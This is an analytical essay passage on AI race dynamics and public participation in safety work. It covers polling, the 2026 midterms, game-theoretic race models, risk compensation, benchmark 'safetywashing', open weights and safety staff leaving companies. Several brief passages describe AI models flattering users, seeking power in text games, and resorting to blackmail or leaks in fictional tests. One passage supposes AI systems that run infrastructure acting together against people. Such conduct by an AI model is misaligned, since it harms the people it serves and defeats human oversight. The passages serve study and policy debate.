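Members of the public who know more about AI tend to be more cautious. Those who scored well on the Future of Life Institute's knowledge test were more likely to see the risks as a good reason not to build advanced AI. Lundgren and Tallberg also found more support for regulation among people who knew more. Yet AI experts are more optimistic than the public. Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs put less weight on safety.

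None of this shows how learning more about AI changes people's views. People who already like AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who are already worried may read more about it. Experts may also have more to gain from progress. To find out, researchers would have to give balanced information about AI to a random half of a sample, then compare the two halves' views.

The trend over time is at best weak evidence that news coverage makes people warier of AI. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, as AI's failures got more coverage. But attitudes had improved over the previous two years, when AI was also constantly in the news.

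### The November 2026 elections

A poll can't measure how much people care about an issue, because they give up nothing by answering. Votes are a better test. AI was prominent in the US midterm elections, and Democrats won both houses of Congress. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues that voters backed AI safeguards (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*).

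Analysts disagree about how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterms. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concludes that it didn't seem to decide votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, thinks anger over data centres helped the Democrats, and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credits anxiety about AI for their gains. Hashim's view fits the polls better, because voters who wanted caution had no obvious party to choose. In September, only 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% trusted neither.

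The campaign groups' results are hard to interpret for a similar reason. Groups concerned with AI spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The largest network, Leading the Future, which Brockman supports, wants light regulation, while Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. Leading the Future's groups spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina's Senate race, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

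Hashim judged that the industry's groups had done poorly and the safety groups well. But most of the Republicans that either side backed in the closest races lost, probably more because Republicans did badly overall than because of AI. Sledge writes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) that the industry's groups also avoided difficult contests after a backlash from both parties. By late October only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

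The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, and the industry's money may have contributed, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

The clearest result came from 41 ballot measures about data centres. Voters rejected the centres in 40 of them, Stan reports. People can worry about a data centre because it is nearby, as they can about radioactive fallout, so these votes don't prove that they fear losing control of AI. But the votes weren't only about the buildings. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was a centre with safety rules for its AI systems and protections for workers. Whatever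 the voters' reasons, the results could slow AI development. The morning after the votes, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, according to Hashim.

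## Whether wider participation in safety research slows or feeds the race

Voters can ask for safer AI, but researchers have to work out how to build it. A call for wider participation could mean that more people should do safety research, that more organisations should build frontier models, or that developers should release their methods or models for anyone to use. These can have opposite effects on the race. A method that reduces the time and money needed to make AI safe gives every competitor less reason to skip that work, while a new company adds to the competition.

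The AI safety field is still small. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 1,100 people worked in it full-time, roughly 600 of them on technical research. The employees' letter of July 2026 had more signatures than that. The field's main centres are the San Francisco Bay Area and London, where the leading companies also have their main laboratories, and many safety researchers work for those companies.

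### Making safety cheaper

In the 2013 race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team's score is its capability minus its level of safety, so each unit of safety costs a full unit of performance. Suppose researchers find methods that reduce this cost to a fraction k, which makes the score c − ks. A team that trims its safety by ε now gains only kε in score, so its chance of winning rises by kε/µ instead of ε/µ. The drawback, that its own AI becomes more likely to fail, is the same as before. When no team knows anyone's capability, the equilibrium becomes

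s = µ/(ken)

When e and µ are both 1, halving the cost of safety lowers the risk of disaster from 50% to 0% for two teams and from 67% to 33% for three.

Competitors don't have to trust each other for this to work. They take more precautions because they gain less by skipping them. But careless competitors have to adopt the method too, which is a reason to publish it rather than keep it as a selling point. Nobody knows how far research could reduce the burden of making AGI safe, since no existing method guarantees control of a very powerful system, however much developers sacrifice for it.

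A larger field would also have more people able to write common standards and check companies' claims, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Evaluators are scarce, and they are more credible if they don't work for the company they are checking.

### When safety gains raise the risk

Safety research can also backfire, because people are more willing to use a technology once it is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models this effect, known as risk compensation.

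Two states compete for a powerful technology. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3 and may move up a level after each round. In every round, a state can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build ("full deployment"), deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. Full deployment gives a state a better chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At level 3 the technology is completely safe, so the world benefits if both states wait until one reaches that level.

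In one of the paper's examples, the leader is at level 2, the laggard is at level 1, enmity is 0.3, and each state has a 25% chance of moving up a level after a round. If the leader deploys the weaker version, it has a 45% chance of winning, a 5% chance of causing a disaster, and a 50% chance that nothing happens. The model's formulas give the following results as researchers make full deployment safer.

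| Chance that a full deployment causes a disaster | What the states do | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait. If the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys the weaker version and the laggard waits. If the laggard catches up, both deploy fully | 9% |
| 15% | Both deploy fully at once | 16% |
| 10% | Both deploy fully at once | 11% |
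| 6% | Both deploy fully at once | 6% |

Reducing the danger of full deployment from 22% to 15% quadruples the overall risk, because both states stop waiting. Reducing the danger further lowers the overall risk, but even when the danger is down to 6%, the overall risk is higher than it was when the technology was too dangerous to use.

The result depends on how much the rivals mind losing. If enmity is 0.6, both states deploy fully even at 22%, which makes the overall risk about 24%. The same improvement to 15% then lowers the overall risk to 16%. Safety research is therefore most clearly useful when the competitors are already taking the biggest risks they can.

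AI companies seem to be in both situations. They release new frontier models every few months, so they are generally not waiting. But Anthropic has said it will hold back new frontier models from general release until it has better filters against misuse, so better filters will bring those releases forward. That could still be a good trade if the filters are good enough. The numbers in the model are invented, so it can't show whether they are.

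Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes keep small safety improvements to themselves until they have a large one. This advice is hard to follow because researchers can't tell where the thresholds are. Keeping a small improvement secret also stops others from using it to make a large one.

They also found that helping a laggard catch up can make a race safer. If enmity is high and even the laggard's older technology has a decent chance of winning, the laggard may gamble on it. Once it has caught up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. But if the laggard was too far behind to gamble, helping it makes the race more dangerous.

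### A bargain between leader and laggard

A leader could also offer knowledge in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models two states that do AI research. In the model, ordinary discoveries bring in income, and research can cause accidents that hurt both states. Each discovery also has a small chance of being the breakthrough that wins the race.

Under the bargain, the laggard stops its own research. Whenever the leader discovers something new, it hands over something older, so the gap between them stays the same. If either side cheats, the deal ends permanently and they race. The leader gets a guaranteed win and fewer accidents. The laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge the leader has already tested, without paying for research.

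The deal between the leader and the laggard can fail if the gap between them is too small or too large. In one example, each round of research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. After the breakthrough, the winner gains 1 per round and the loser loses 4. The deal holds if the laggard is two discoveries behind. At one discovery behind, the laggard would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning. At three or more, the leader would rather race, because it will probably win without sharing in return for the laggard's restraint. If the loser loses only 1 per round, the leader refuses to share at any gap.

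Offering a laggard knowledge is sometimes a better way to get it to stop racing than offering it money. If the leader pays the laggard to stop, the gap widens until the laggard is no longer a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. A laggard that foresees this will race while it still can. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for breaking its promise. The agreement can hold even when the leader can't detect secret research, because the laggard would have to pay for that research and an accident could expose it.

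The precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and got access to civilian nuclear technology. About forty countries could build a bomb, but only nine have done so. Alliances are also part of the reason so few have. As Stafford and Trager acknowledge, some research links civilian nuclear help to a greater chance that a country will seek weapons, although joining the treaty seems to lower that chance.

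The United States and China would find the bargain hard to reach. China would have to accept America getting AGI first, and the American government currently restricts chip sales to China rather than offering it technology. The model also leaves out the possibility that the winner loses control of its AI. A laggard that feared this would want a say in the leader's safety precautions, as well as a share of its older discoveries.

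### Safety research that improved the product

The best-known example of safety research that fed the race is training from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the first model trains to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version in 2017, as a way to teach an AI goals too complicated to write down.

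In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times as large. It used the method for ChatGPT that November, and competitors hurried to release chatbots. The training was real safety work, because it made models less likely to insult people or help with crimes, but it also turned models that had mainly interested researchers into a product customers would pay for.

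It is hard to say how much this sped up the race. Companies badly wanted their models to follow instructions and would probably have found a way before long. Safety researchers may have given them the method anywhere from a few months to a year or two early.

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, measured how closely safety test results track general capability. They combined a dozen capability tests into one score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on various safety tests. A correlation of 100% means the order was identical, and −100% means it was reversed.

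| What the safety test measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| Quality of conversation, as a measure of alignment | 79% |
| Not seeking power in text-based games | −46% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | −67% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two ordinary capability tests was 67.5%. So the first three safety tests mostly measured how capable a model was, and a company could raise its score just by training a bigger model. More capable models did worse on the last two tests.

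Companies have a commercial reason to work on any aspect of safety that improves as models become more capable, so extra volunteers working on it add little safety and may speed up product development. Companies have less reason to work on problems that greater capability doesn't solve. But the correlations come from comparing finished models, not from tracing the effects of research, so it's possible that research to reduce flattery would also make models more useful.

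Newer tests also suggest that more capable models aren't necessarily safer. In *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, the correlation between safety and general quality was only about 0.10. In *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test about human rights in people's lives, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than its Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues found that models with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios.

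The tests themselves are often poor. In one that Wang and colleagues examined, a model judges whether an AI agent behaved unsafely. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models they scored. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests with the same label often ranked the models quite differently. Scores on one popular bias test, often the only one that companies report for a new model, correlated more closely with reasoning ability than with scores on other bias tests.

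Developing better tests is therefore a good project for outsiders. A company under pressure to release has little reason to replace a test that makes its model look good, and a university group can do much of the work without training a frontier model. Better tests would also make it harder for a company to pass off a capability gain as a safety gain.

### The case against alignment as a goal

The physicist Michael Nielsen has a broader objection to alignment research. He thinks the main danger of superintelligence is the power it would give people, whether or not it escaped their control. The deep understanding of nature needed to cure diseases can also help people design new ones, just as quantum mechanics led to both modern electronics and nuclear weapons. Alignment research makes AI systems more useful and so brings superintelligence closer, but it does little to protect the world, because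 somebody will build a version without the restraints. He would rather people worked on institutions, laws and defences.

His argument works well against research that makes a model more obedient, because an obedient model will also help a terrorist unless something else stops it. It is weaker against research on detecting deception or monitoring agents, which would do little to help someone misuse a model. People could also lose control of AI without any new weapon, for example if AI systems ran most of their infrastructure and then acted together against them. Better laws would not help much if nobody knew how to make the systems follow them.

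An aligned superintelligence might also refuse to develop dangerous technologies, or help people defend against them. That would answer Nielsen's objection only if the owner of the first such system wanted it to behave that way. His list of alternatives is still useful to anyone who wants to take part, because it includes work for lawyers, biologists and teachers that doesn't improve AI models.

### Companies founded to make AI safe

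Some people who worried about AI responded by building it. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in December 2015, partly because they feared that one company might control a superhuman AI. They planned to make the technology available to everybody. In an interview at the time, Altman argued that many AIs could stop the occasional bad actor.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected that same month in *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her AI until she is sure it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't bother. Dr. Amoral is faster, so Dr. Good can win only if she has better researchers. If she publishes her work as she goes, he can download it and switch it on while she is still testing.

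OpenAI soon shared less of its work. By 2020 it was selling access to GPT-3 without releasing the model's weights. It also remained a competitor. In 2021 a group of former employees led by Dario Amodei founded Anthropic because they wanted a company that put more emphasis on safety. Two of the three leading American developers therefore exist partly because their founders were worried about AI.

The 2013 race model gives a rough idea of how much such a company's research must achieve to offset the risk it adds by joining. If a third company joins two bitter rivals (with µ at 1) and behaves as they do, the risk of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. To bring the risk back to 50%, the newcomer's research would have to reduce how much safety precautions slow every company by a third.

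If the newcomer instead keeps full safety whatever its rivals do, and is no more capable than they are, it wins fewer than 4% of races. The other two reduce their safety from 0.50 to 0.48, and the risk stays at about 50%. In this model, one company keeping full safety barely reduces the risk unless it is well ahead or changes what the others do.

Anthropic argues that its participation does change what other AI companies do, because, as Amodei puts it, a careful company pushes others to improve. It has also long said that powerful AI is coming anyway and that much safety research needs the most capable models. The claim about research has some support, since several kinds of bad behaviour get worse as models improve, and researchers can't study those in weak systems. But outside researchers can also study a frontier model if its maker lets them in, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging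 Face, so they don't need to found a new company to do this work.

Anthropic's early history supports both sides. The company said in 2023 that it had trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and Anthropic put Claude on sale in March 2023. So a careful company held back a product for most of a year, but this didn't stop the rush, and the company then joined it.

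### Whether safety staff should leave

Yoshua Bengio, who helped invent the methods behind modern AI, thinks safety researchers have spent long enough trying to work from inside frontier AI companies. He addressed his open letter of 8 October, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that for years he had played down his colleagues' warnings because he loved his research, telling himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would find the fixes in time.

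Joe Benton quit Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety, because falling behind would do it too much harm. He thinks Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck.

The main argument for staying is that some failures, such as the false tip to Philadelphia's police, come to light only from inside. If the staff who care most about such failures left, their replacements might look less carefully for them. Those who stay can also speak out. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key staff still at Anthropic publicly backed a departing colleague's warning in September. A month later, OpenAI dismissed three safety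 researchers, which suggests that there are limits to what a company will accept.

The precedent of training from human feedback complicates the case for safety researchers staying at AI companies. If their work makes a model fit to sell, the company can release it sooner, whatever they intended. The case for staying is stronger for someone who monitors the company's agents or reports incidents than for someone who makes the next product better behaved.

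Where people go also affects the race. A researcher who leaves to found or join another frontier company adds to the competition. Benton instead took his knowledge of a frontier company to an evaluator that critics say is understaffed. Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build a safer kind of AI that would not act for itself, although critics expect frontier companies to be too far ahead by the time it is ready.

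### Open methods and open weights

In a 2017 paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness about safety methods and about a developer's goals was probably good in both the short and the long run. Openness about source code, scientific results and perhaps capabilities would mostly help people in the short run. But it could also leave competitors closer together when advanced AI arrived, and a developer might then lose the race by using any safety method that caused a delay.

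That distinction has held up well in principle, but it is hard to apply. Publishing an account of training from human feedback shared a safety method, but competitors could also use it to build a better chatbot. Methods for detecting deception or isolating an agent during a test are a clearer case, because they help a careful company without making a careless one's model more powerful.

Releasing a model's weights helps safety research. Anyone could download many of the models that Ren and colleagues tested and some of those that Desai and colleagues used. Outsiders who have the weights can examine a model's internal workings and repeat somebody else's experiment years later. They can also test a model's behaviour through a company's paid service, but the company can change or withdraw the model at any time.

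The drawback of releasing a model's weights is that nobody can take them back. A team led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt spent only a few hundred dollars on extra training to make an early, weak open model far more helpful to someone trying to obtain a pandemic virus. Anyone can now download Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is still good at hacking despite the company's attempt to limit that skill.

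Open weights could affect the race in two ways. They help followers catch up, which shortens the lead a careful developer would need to stop for safety. They also make it less profitable to be slightly ahead, since customers can soon get something similar for free, and this gives competitors less reason to take risks. The second effect probably matters for ordinary products, but it would do little to restrain a company or government that expected the first AGI to bring a permanent advantage.

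Alexander accepted that openness would do little harm if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He worried that AI might jump from animal-level to superhuman ability within weeks, which has not happened. In the decade since he wrote, people have released many powerful models without causing a catastrophe. That record is only modestly reassuring, because his argument was about the last stage of the race, when a careless user could download something close to superintelligence.

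A developer could get many of the research benefits by waiting to release a model until better ones had been in use for about a year. This would resemble the bargain in which a leader shares its older discoveries in return for a promise to hold back, except that the people downloading the model would have made no such promise.

### Asking the public for solutions

People can also take part by looking for ways to avoid the dangers of an AI race. GoodAI, a Czech company that was trying to build general AI, held a workshop in Tokyo in October 2017 and opened a public contest for ideas in January 2018. Anyone could submit an essay, a proposed solution or a way of analysing the problem. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who ran the contest, argued that a public search would build trust and that the subject was relevant to everyone.

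The workshop produced some sensible ideas. One was that coming second had to be acceptable, which in the race models means lowering enmity. Another was to have developers agree on rules while imagining that somebody else would win. But the participants came mostly from universities, research groups and GoodAI itself. None represented OpenAI or DeepMind, and an idea for sharing the winnings is of little use until the likely winners agree to it.

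Rosa and colleagues also wanted to avoid alarming people, in case alarm led to excessive regulation. That view was convenient for a company building general AI, though many people with no such interest shared it in 2017. Rosa and colleagues left open how much of any solution it would be wise to publish.

### Where more people would help

The evidence favours adding outside researchers over adding frontier companies. A new developer puts more pressure on the others as soon as it starts, but it may never raise their standards as hoped. The case for outside researchers is strongest in work that competing companies neglect, such as detecting deception, monitoring agents, building honest tests and checking companies' claims. Publishing the results usually helps, since a safety method does the most good when even the least careful competitor can use it.

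Risk compensation is the main reason for doubt, because even good research may persuade a company to release a model it would otherwise have kept back. An individual researcher can do little about that, but regulators could limit the risk a model may pose at release and lower that limit as safety methods improve, so that companies couldn't use every gain in safety to go faster.
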